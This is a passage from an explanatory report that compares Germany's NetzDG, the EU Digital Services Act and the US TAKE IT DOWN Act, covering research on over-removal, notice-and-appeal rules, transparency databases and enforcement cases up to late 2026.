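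The legal scholar Marc Liesching and colleagues reached a different conclusion in March 2021. They set out criteria for over-removal, applied them to the available data and found signs of it, according to the parliamentary questions put to the federal government. They also concluded, from the Office's record on fines and the official monitoring reports on complaints procedures, that the Act probably had no direct and significant regulatory effect. Both findings could be true if most of the over-removal took place under the networks' own rules. The Act could then be responsible only indirectly, by having pushed networks to tighten those rules.

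Part of this dispute is about what counts as over-removal. The German government argued that deleting a lawful post under house rules is not automatically over-removal, since a network may prohibit things that the law allows. This is reasonable for spam or nudity, but less convincing when a network deletes a lawful political comment because applying a broad rule is safer than making a careful legal judgement. The reports do not include the networks' motives, so they cannot be used to determine which kind of case was more common.

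For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden and assessed whether those that later disappeared were legal. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal.

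The study is good evidence that deletion reaches far beyond unlawful speech, but weak evidence that the NetzDG was the reason. Sweden had no such law, yet 94.6% of the deleted comments there were lawful on both platforms. The difference of four or five percentage points between the two countries could have other causes, including differences in their criminal laws. An outsider also cannot tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the author deleted a comment.

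### Evidence that the Act reduced hate

Two groups of economists avoided the problem of house rules by measuring what remained online, whatever the grounds for removal. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German tweets on sensitive topics, such as migration, with similar tweets from Austria before and after the Act took effect. If hate speech would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, any extra fall in Germany is the effect of the Act. The researchers found that the intensity of hate speech, as scored by software, fell by about two percentage points.

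*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) also found that posts became less hateful. It then examined crime, since the Act should have had more effect in towns where many people followed the far-right party Alternative for Germany on Facebook. Crimes against refugees fell by about 1% more for each standard deviation of additional far-right Facebook use. The effect is small, and the estimate assumes that crime in towns with high and low use would otherwise have moved in parallel. Still, it is evidence about physical safety that the networks' own reports could not have provided.

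Both studies suggest that the Act changed behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with Liesching and colleagues' conclusion. Neither shows that the networks made accurate decisions. Hate speech would also fall if networks deleted lawful and unlawful posts alike, or if users wrote more carefully because they expected deletion.

### Few fines, and none for leaving content online

Before the Act passed, the government expected the Office to receive about 25,000 reports a year that networks were failing in their duties, 24,500 of them spam. The Office received about 1,120 in the 27 months to the end of 2019, and it told Eifert that nearly all of those about failure to remove content were substantiated. It needed more senior lawyers and fewer clerks than planned. These reports came from members of the public, though, and companies that face a penalty for not reporting might send more worthless reports.

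Each report took a lot of work. One mistake could not normally justify a fine, but the Office still examined every post fully because it had to decide whether to refer it to prosecutors. Eifert thought this duplicated the prosecutors' work. By 31 May 2020, the Office had opened about 1,440 cases, dropped 583 and imposed one fine, according to a statement from the Office published by the Bundestag.

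The Office imposed that fine of €2 million on Facebook in July 2019 because the company's first report gave incomplete figures for complaints, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). The Office objected that Facebook steered users towards the ordinary reporting button and then left their complaints out of the count. *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019) adds that information on the language skills of staff was also incomplete. The fine was still not final at the end of May 2020.

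Pressure from the Office improved the reports. By the end of 2019, the Office had opened 24 cases about reporting duties, and it told Eifert that several networks had made extensive changes in response to its objections. In over two years, it received only one tip from outside about a defective report, and it was already investigating that company. Users can see that a network has left a hateful post up, but not whether it has counted every complaint, so an authority that relies on company reports has to check them itself.

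The Office had an address for Facebook where it could send a fine, but it repeatedly failed to deliver documents to the messaging service Telegram, which is based in Dubai. It had opened two cases against Telegram, one for lacking an easily recognisable way to report criminal content and the other for lacking an agent in Germany to receive legal papers. The government finally made contact with Telegram's management early in 2022, and Telegram then blocked 64 channels, according to a parliamentary paper published by the Bundestag.

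In October 2022 the Office fined Telegram €4.25 million in the first case and €875,000 in the second, according to the marketing news site OMKB. Telegram objected, but the Office confirmed the fines in April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. A court in Bonn then overturned both because the Office had issued them against the wrong company, according to heise online's *Wrong recipient*. More than a year of formal proceedings had produced no fine that stood, although the informal meeting had led to the blocking of 64 channels.

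The case against Twitter tested the Act's main purpose most directly. In April 2023 the Office announced that it was pursuing the company for a systemic failure to remove unlawful content on time. The evidence was a series of similar insults against one person, which users had reported over about four months. The Office asked the court in Bonn to rule whether the posts were unlawful, but the case does not appear to have led to a fine. The fines against Facebook and Telegram concerned reports, complaint forms and a missing agent. Failures of this kind are much easier to prove than a pattern of wrong decisions, each of which may need its own legal analysis.

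### The duty to tell the police, and the end of the Act

Parliament extended the Act in 2021. The Bundestag's *Draft Act amending the Network Enforcement Act* (2021) proposed that networks describe any software they used to detect unlawful content and state whether a removal was based on their own rules or on German law. Complainants and the users who had posted the content gained the right to ask a network to review its decision. Eifert had warned that limiting such a right to removals under German law would give networks another reason to rely on their own rules.

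Another new provision, section 3a, is the part of the NetzDG that most resembles AI incident reporting. When a network removed content after a complaint and saw concrete signs of certain serious offences, it had to send the content to the Federal Criminal Police Office, together with data that could identify the user. Removal alone was no longer enough, because a person whose threat has been deleted may still intend to carry it out. Under this duty, a private company would pass people's data to the police based on its own reading of criminal law.

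Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, sued in the summer of 2021, before the duty took effect. They relied largely on the EU's country-of-origin principle, under which an online company answers mainly to the law of the member state where it is based, which for both companies is Ireland. Other states can impose their own measures only in limited circumstances, for example to fight crime. The German government maintained that the NetzDG fell within this exception. In an opinion published by the Bundestag, Liesching had argued that it did not, because the Act covered all large networks in the German market, wherever in the EU they were based.

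In March 2022 the Cologne Administrative Court sided with the companies on section 3a in interim rulings. They did not have to send content to the police for the time being, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The court also found that the Office of Justice was not independent enough of the government to supervise video platforms, but it let the new review procedure stand. Google and Meta were two of the largest potential sources of reports, so the rulings left little evidence of whether section 3a would have overwhelmed the police.

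In November 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok had brought over a similar Austrian law. It held that a member state cannot impose general obligations on a whole category of online services based elsewhere in the EU, and can act only against a specific service. The judgment did not directly concern the NetzDG, but its reasoning undermined the Act's application to every large network with its European base in Ireland. The EU had already adopted a replacement, the Digital Services Act, which applied in full from February 2024. Germany repealed almost all of the NetzDG that May.

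## The EU Digital Services Act: reasons, appeals and audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced the NetzDG's fixed deadlines with rules on how a platform reaches a decision, explains it and lets people contest it. It began applying to the largest platforms in late August 2023, about six months before other platforms.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets duties that grow with a company's size and role. Every company that stores users' material must accept notices, explain its restrictions and tell the authorities about certain suspected crimes. Online platforms, except small firms, must also handle appeals. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess the risks they create and pay for a yearly audit. The European Commission supervises these largest services together with national regulators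 called Digital Services Coordinators. The coordinators also oversee the smaller services.

### From a decision to an outside appeal

Suppose a mechanic sells used bicycle parts through a large social network, and someone reports that one of his photographs shows a stolen bicycle. Article 16 governs this notice, which needs the same elements as the restaurant owner's complaint about a review, though people who report child sexual abuse can leave out their names. The network must tell the sender if it uses software to handle the notice or make the decision.

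The network removes the photograph and suspends the mechanic's account. Under Article 17, it must send him a statement of reasons that describes the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts behind it, any use of software, the law or house rule applied, and the ways to appeal. A network must also send this statement if it shows a post to fewer people, cuts off a user's payments, or removes content under its house rules. Some networks in Germany had believed that the NetzDG did not cover removals under house rules.

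Article 20 gives the mechanic at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. If the network had left the photograph up, the person who reported it could have used the same procedure. Software can help with these complaints, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The network must handle the complaint, whereas a US platform can ignore a counter-notice at little legal risk, as Verfassungsblog points out.

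The mechanic can also go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies, and the mechanic chooses among them. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 if the case is very complex, and it charges him little or nothing. If he wins, the network pays the body's fees and his reasonable expenses. If he loses, he owes the network nothing unless he clearly acted in bad faith. The network must take part in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

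This resembles the version of Fiala and Husovec's maze experiment in which outside appeals, paid for by the platform, almost eliminated the bias towards removal. The effect on a real network is probably much weaker, because few users will take a case that far. If a case costs the network €200 and one in a thousand wrongly treated users brings one, each wrongful removal costs the network an average of only 20 cents more. That average depends as much on the share of users who appeal as on the fee.

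### Better notices and worse ones

Platforms can't give every notice the same attention, so Article 22 creates "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants this status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. The platform still decides whether the reported content is unlawful.

The order in which a platform reviews notices affects how much unlawful content it finds. For example, a platform might receive 1,000 notices a day and have time to review 200. Trusted flaggers send 100 of the notices, and 90% of those are correct, compared with 20% of the other 900. Reviewers can expect to find 54 unlawful items if they pick notices at random, and 110 if they start with the trusted flaggers' notices.

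Verfassungsblog compares this with the DMCA, which in effect treats anyone who claims to act for a copyright owner as a trusted flagger, including companies that send notices automatically. Under the DSA, a regulator can withdraw trusted flagger status. Platforms must tell the regulator if a flagger sends a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported notices, and the flagger loses its priority while the regulator investigates. Flaggers must also publish yearly reports on their notices.

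Under Article 23, a platform must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, and then stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. It must consider the number of bad notices, their share of the total, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the sender's intentions. An agent with 1,000 bad notices among a million would therefore be assessed differently from a person whose 20 notices were all baseless. The article also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

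The DSA does not give users a right to sue the sender of a bad notice, though they can seek compensation from a platform that handles their case inadequately. A suspended sender loses time and access but no money. The penalty is mild, but platforms can impose it without a court, whereas hardly anyone has successfully used the DMCA's right to sue senders.

### Why there is no general number of hours

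Article 16 requires decisions that are "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective". According to the Act's preamble, the right speed depends on the type of content and the urgency, and a platform should act without delay on a threat to someone's life or safety. The preamble cites a voluntary 2016 code that set a benchmark of under 24 hours for hate speech, and states that other content may need more or less time.

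A single time limit would be hard to fit to every case. Twenty-four hours is far too slow for a bomb threat, but it may be too short to find out whether a company falsified its accounts. In the second case, a platform facing a fine for lateness would have to guess, and deletion would usually be the safer guess. The rule also requires platforms to be "diligent", so a platform that deleted every reported post within a minute, without review by a person or software, would still break it.

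Without a fixed time limit, officials find it harder to prove that a platform acted late, as Eifert warned in Germany. The DSA partly compensates by requiring platforms to publish the median time they take to act on notices. But a median can hide long delays. If a platform handles 600 notices within an hour and leaves 400 for six weeks, its median is still under an hour.

Extreme delay is easier to prove. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the Commission fined the shopping platform AliExpress in July 2026, it found that counterfeit clothing, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics had stayed online for weeks, even after being flagged. The decision concerned how the company handled risk across its whole service, so it did not settle how many days a platform may take to act on a single notice.

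### The duty to tell the police

Article 18 is the part of the DSA closest to AI incident reporting. If a host becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities in the EU country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or the EU police agency Europol, or both.

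A moderator reviewing a harassment complaint might find a message in which a man describes his plan to attack a school in Lyon on Friday. The network would break Article 18 if it deleted the message and suspended the man within minutes but did not alert the authorities, because the children would remain in danger. The duty to report begins when the network becomes aware of the threat, and the deadline is again "promptly" rather than a fixed number of hours.

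The NetzDG's duty to inform the police applied after a complaint had led to a removal, and it covered a longer list of offences. Article 18 requires neither a complaint nor a removal, but it is limited to threats to life or safety. This narrower scope should reduce trivial reports. Article 18 also leaves the first judgement to the host, since suspicion is enough to trigger the duty and the host decides what looks suspicious.

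The Article 18 reporting duty is hard to assess from outside for two reasons. First, the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users post, so a host that looks for less may learn of fewer crimes to report. Second, Article 15, which lists what platforms must publish, includes notices, complaints and orders from authorities but omits reports made under Article 18. Transparency reports therefore need not show whether the police receive too many of these reports or too few.

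### Risk assessments, crisis measures and audits

Article 34 requires the largest services to look for patterns, whereas the duties described so far start with a single post, complaint or suspected crime. These companies must assess how the design and use of their services could spread illegal content, restrict fundamental rights, distort elections or harm people's health. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing recommendation software or adding reviewers.

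Under Article 36, when there is a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require a large service to assess whether it is making the threat worse and to take measures if so. The Commission acts on a recommendation from the board of national regulators. The service chooses the measures, and the obligation lasts up to three months and can be extended once by up to three more.

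Under Article 37, the service must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance each year. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the service has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't. The auditor must not have done certain other work for the company in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the company selects and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to antagonise it. The service later publishes the audit and its risk assessment, but can remove confidential information beforehand.

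The European Commission's findings on Meta give reason to doubt that annual assessments control problems by themselves. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, presents evidence that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

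Stan reports that AliExpress judged its moderation by a single metric that made the results look good, while the company's own tests showed much worse results. An auditor or regulator who saw only that metric could have concluded that the system worked. The Commission's tests showed that AliExpress had promoted illegal products to shoppers before taking them down. The Commission also found that the company did not enforce its penalties for sellers, so shops with flagged products kept trading.

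### What the public database shows

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the Commission, which publishes them in the DSA Transparency Database. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) call the database revolutionary compared with transparency reports or audits, because outsiders can see individual decisions as well as totals for six months or more.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. It covered 353.12 million statements from eight large social networks, or 23.8% of the database. The rest came from other large services, such as shopping sites and app stores. These figures imply a total of almost 1.5 billion statements, or about 15 million a day.

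The researchers compared the database with the networks' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. They partly blamed the networks, which did not fully follow the database's structure, and partly the structure, which did not suit everything the networks had to report. Their work shows the value of keeping two separate records, because a false total can look plausible until someone compares it with the individual decisions behind it.

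*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X did. Stricter rules or different content may explain part of this gap, but its size suggests that the companies also counted different things. Most networks made most of their decisions with software, but X reported that people had made all of its decisions, which is hard to believe for a network of that size.

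Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements submitted in November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but called compliance problematic, because the form gave platforms broad discretion over what to disclose. A platform could complete the required fields and still reveal little about its reasoning.

Later research suggests this problem persists. The form now has 35 fields, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), and platforms must choose one of 17 broad categories. Two fields for more detail about the category are optional. Article 17 requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", but no official benchmark defines how precise that is. Most explanations cite only a breach of the platform's terms. The mechanic might learn that he broke the rules on prohibited goods without learning which bicycle part was the problem.

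*Record Sufficiency* (2026) used a language model to code 25 published statements, one per platform, and a researcher checked the results. Every statement named the platform and indicated whether the decision was automated. Platforms can also state whether content they removed under their own rules was illegal, but only five of the 25 statements answered "no". The sample is too small to support estimates for the whole database. The study did not examine the versions that platforms sent to users, which can contain more detail because the public copies must leave out personal data.

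Together, these studies suggest that researchers can use the database to catch companies contradicting themselves and to see how much they rely on software and their own rules. It can't show how many decisions were wrong, because it doesn't contain the posts. The Lumen archive of copyright notices is more useful for that purpose because it preserves links to the material.

### Common templates and the trouble with appeal rates

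Platforms also publish totals in transparency reports. Until recently each company designed its own tables, as networks had under the NetzDG. In November 2024 the Commission adopted common templates, which fix the categories, file format and reporting periods. Companies had to collect data in this form from July 2025, and the first reports were due early in 2026. The largest services report every six months and other companies once a year. The Commission also aligned the database's categories with the templates so researchers can compare the two more easily.

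The templates should stop one company from counting complaints while another counts posts, but they can't ensure that complaining is equally easy on every platform. When the first common reporting period began, Facebook and Instagram users needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the form for illegal content, so Meta's number of notices would have been low even if it had counted every one correctly.

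The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their decisions and how many decisions they reverse. A high reversal rate does not prove that most removals are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose content was removed.

A platform that makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them mistaken, has an error rate of 10%. If half of the wrongly treated users appeal, but only 5% of the others do, there will be 95 appeals. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will reverse 50 removals, or 53% of those appealed. That reversal rate is more than five times the error rate, and it omits the 50 wrongly treated users who never appealed.

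The design of the appeal form can push the rate the other way. In October 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). A user who can't prove ownership of a hacked page may lose an appeal that deserved to succeed. A better estimate of the error rate would require independent reviewers to examine a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody contested.

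### Enforcement to December 2026

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also accept commitments from the company and make them legally binding, which ends that part of the case without a fine. By early December 2026 it had imposed three fines.

| Company and subject | Case opened | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the scheme, August 2024 | Under 4 months |
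| X: account badges, advertising records and data for researchers | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Just under 24 months |
| Temu: assessment of risks from illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 18 to 19 months |
| AliExpress: illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta: tools for notices and appeals | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |

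X received the first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025. The company let anyone buy the blue checkmark that had once indicated a verified identity, which regulators called a deceptive design that could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). The Commission also found that X's public record of advertisements lacked important information and that the company obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. None of these breaches involved a decision to keep or remove a particular post.

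The Temu and AliExpress cases went further into how a company manages illegal material, but they too concerned systemic failure. A fine does not end such a case. In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan from Temu that includes a risk analysis specific to its marketplace and "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to carry out the plan, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* also accuses the company of failing to take adequate measures against illegal products, a separate duty from assessing the risk.

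The case about Meta's reporting tools is the most direct test of the notice-and-action rules. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) says the Commission found the process so long and demanding that many users gave up. Because a platform can lose its protection from liability after receiving a notice, platforms have a financial reason to make notices hard to send, whatever Meta's motives were. Germany had objected years earlier to the way Facebook steered users away from its NetzDG form.

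On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding. The reporting form must be no more than two clicks away, and Meta will fill in the web address and the names of signed-in users. People will be able to choose a category such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation, and Meta will remove prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. The Commission gave Meta four months to make the changes, so they could take effect almost three years after the case opened (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*).

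A Commission spokesman welcomed the agreement as the kind of change in design and behaviour that the DSA is meant to bring about. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and how much of the work software will do, and she wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her cases come from people who sought help, so they can't show how common such suspensions are. Her objection is still fair, because the new form will help users make their case but the commitments leave open how quickly and carefully Meta must consider it.

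Because the case was settled, there is also no final decision on whether Meta's old tool broke the law. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not amount to a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. Another company with a ten-click form has a strong hint about what the Commission expects, but no ruling that a court could confirm or overturn.

Other cases remain open. The European Commission (2026) announced in November that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reported in July that officials had found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, including endless scrolling and autoplay, violated the Act. Meta also faces inquiries into disinformation and the visibility of political content.

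Apart from TikTok's rewards scheme, the cases in the table took between a year and a half and more than two and a half years. That may be reasonable for a dispute about a company's whole system, with millions of decisions to examine and a right of defence to respect, but it is far too slow to limit the harm from a single dangerous event. The TikTok case moved faster in part because it concerned one recently launched feature that the company could withdraw.

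### The charge of censorship

X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million fine. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The case is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

American officials have criticised the DSA as online censorship. According to Cook and Chan, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens, and that it enforces them objectively. According to AFP's *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine* (2026), he called the case against X "very solid" and said the Commission had plenty of evidence.

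The charge of censorship doesn't fit this fine well, since X could comply without deleting any posts. The charge is stronger against the DSA's broader duties. Goldman and Schwemer warned in their Verfassungsblog article that investigations signal to companies what a government wants, and that these signals may be biased. They saw the greatest danger in the rules on risk assessment and mitigation, because a regulator could treat lawful but unwelcome speech as a risk that a platform had failed to reduce. The DSA's statements of reasons and appeals give users some protection against this, but they can't prevent a platform from adopting stricter house rules to please a regulator and then applying them correctly.

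In its announcement, the Justice Department instead objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory and treated Musk personally and his unrelated American companies as part of the "provider" of X. The Commission based the fine on the turnover of the whole group that Musk ultimately controls, or that of X Holdings. The maximum fine depends on the provider's turnover, so if the court rejects this approach, the Commission may have to set lower limits for other platforms that belong to larger groups.

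## The US TAKE IT DOWN Act: 48 hours for intimate images

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person it shows reports that someone published it without consent. The law covers real images and convincing fakes made with AI, and it leaves out most of the DSA's procedural safeguards. According to Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Congress was responding to a case from October 2023. Classmates of two high school students had run photographs from the students' social media profiles through "nudify" tools, which generate fake nudes from ordinary pictures. The students' families then asked for a federal law.

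### The crime and the duty to remove

The first part of the Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. For a real image, they must also show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy. For a fake, they must show that the person did not consent to its publication. A fake counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic image. The crime does not cover images of an adult that are a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

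The second part is a notice-and-action law, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. A teacher who finds a fake nude of herself on a discussion forum can send the forum a written removal request. She must sign it, say where the image is, give her contact details and state her good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant supporting information. Someone she authorises can do this for her. The forum must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any "known identical copies".

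These duties apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' content, including messages, videos and games. They also apply to any site that regularly hosts intimate images published without consent. Broadband providers, e-mail and sites that mostly publish material they have selected are exempt. The Act sets no minimum size, so a forum run by one volunteer has the same 48 hours as Facebook. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan advise even organisations that offer a forum only as a sideline to consider complying, because it is unclear how broadly the authorities will interpret the definition.

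The removal duty covers more than the crime does, because the exception for matters of public concern appears only in the criminal part of the Act. If an intimate photograph exposes a politician's misconduct, publishing it may be lawful, but the politician could still ask a social network to take it down within 48 hours.

### What the Act leaves out

Users have no right to file a counter-notice, and a platform does not have to tell them that it has removed their post. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and does not require even the limited sworn statement that the DMCA requires from senders.

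The Act also does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how they respond. Unless platforms volunteer records like those researchers used to study the earlier laws, outsiders will not be able to estimate how often platforms remove lawful images or miss the deadline.

The Act protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, as long as the facts made its publication appear unlawful. A platform that fails to remove an unlawful image may have to pay a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the Act.

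Depending on how often the FTC penalises violations, the Act could lead platforms to remove many lawful images or leave many unlawful ones online. If one in every thousand unlawful images left online led to the full penalty, each would cost the platform about $53 on average. A platform that loses $1 in goodwill by deleting a lawful image would then remove any image with more than about a 2% chance of being unlawful. If the FTC penalised only one in 100,000, the average cost would fall to 53 cents and the threshold would rise to about 65%.

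The Act lists what a request must contain but does not explain how a platform should check the claim or what to do if it has doubts. In its guide for businesses, the FTC advises platforms to tell people when they have not removed an image, and why. The agency therefore seems to accept that platforms can refuse some requests, but the guide does not specify which ones.

### The audit of X

Before the Act, no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images at the request of the person shown. Victims who had taken the pictures themselves could use copyright law instead, because the photographer normally owns the copyright. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the legal basis of a removal request mattered.

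The researchers used AI to generate five nude images, each of a different young white woman. They ran the images through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, with the same hashtags, for a total of 50 posts. Posing as the women, the researchers reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. They monitored the posts for three weeks.

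| Result after 21 days | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Accounts that posted them | X temporarily suspended all five | X took no action |

X's own policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted such images.

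X removed all the copyright-reported copies of each woman's image within minutes of one another, so it probably made closer to five decisions than 25. Chance is still a poor explanation. If X had handled ten batches, one per woman per channel, and removed five at random, the chance that all five would be copyright batches is 1 in 252.

The result fits X's incentives, since it would have risked large damages by ignoring a valid copyright notice but broke only its own policy by ignoring a nudity report. Li concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*).

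That is a fair reading of how X behaved in 2024, but the audit could not isolate the effect of the law. X already received more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and had a working system for them, which a new legal duty would not immediately create. The forms also differed. X required official identification for a nudity report. The women did not exist, so doubts about their identity could explain some of the inaction, though not X's failure to reply at all. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original image and a legal declaration. When the researchers sent a brief copyright message in a trial run, X asked for more information.

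The test also covered only one platform, and the posts averaged about eight views each. X might have noticed a widely shared image sooner, or treated a report about a man or a Black woman differently. A companion study, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that hosts across the wider web removed only 4% of reported web addresses within 48 hours. The sites most often reported for non-commercial intimate images were small. A law can speed up removal at a large company with lawyers and a complaints department and still have little effect on the sites that host many of these images.

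The audit also contains some evidence of over-removal. The copyright claims came from invented people with randomly generated addresses, and X accepted all 25. X evidently checked that the forms were complete, but not that the claimants were real. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires less information than the DMCA, so a false request under it should be at least as easy to send.

### Enforcement since May 2026

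The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to submit them. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Apple and X, to remind them of the deadline. In a blog post for businesses, the FTC (2026) said it was monitoring platforms and investigating violations.

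Most large platforms had a form ready. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report a fake intimate image on all but one, Apple's App Store. X had added an option for reports under the Act. Bluesky required an account to report an image, although the Act protects people whether or not they use the platform. The checks did not cover what platforms did with the reports. Repeating the 2024 audit through X's new option would test the law much better.

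On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In its published template, the FTC (2026) told each recipient that its site appeared to be breaking the Act, including by not giving people a way to request removal. Recipients had 48 hours to contact the agency about their plans to comply. The letter was not a formal finding of a violation. The template's file name refers to "nudify" services, which suggests that the FTC is willing to treat at least some image generators as covered platforms.

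No FTC lawsuit or penalty against a platform under the Act was publicly known by early December 2026. In September the agency was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The Act does not require the FTC to publish the number of complaints it receives, and the agency's enforcement announcements give no figure. Six months is a short time to build a case, as the slow start to fines under the DSA suggests. But without complaint figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the lack of penalties means that platforms are complying or that the FTC has not yet acted against those that are violating the Act.

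Criminal enforcement has gone further. In April 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors believed he was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 and sent a fake pornographic video of one of them to her co-workers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

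In September a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The sentence covers all his crimes, and the Act's maximum of two or three years per offence could account for only part of it. Other prosecutions have followed. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays a report that federal prosecutors have found the law useful but that the cases raise serious questions.

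The authorities have also seized whole websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized sites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In October the department announced two more seizures in *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), this time of sites used to share images of child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate images. Seizure does not depend on a site's cooperation, so it can work against operators who would ignore removal requests.

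### False requests, encryption and selective enforcement

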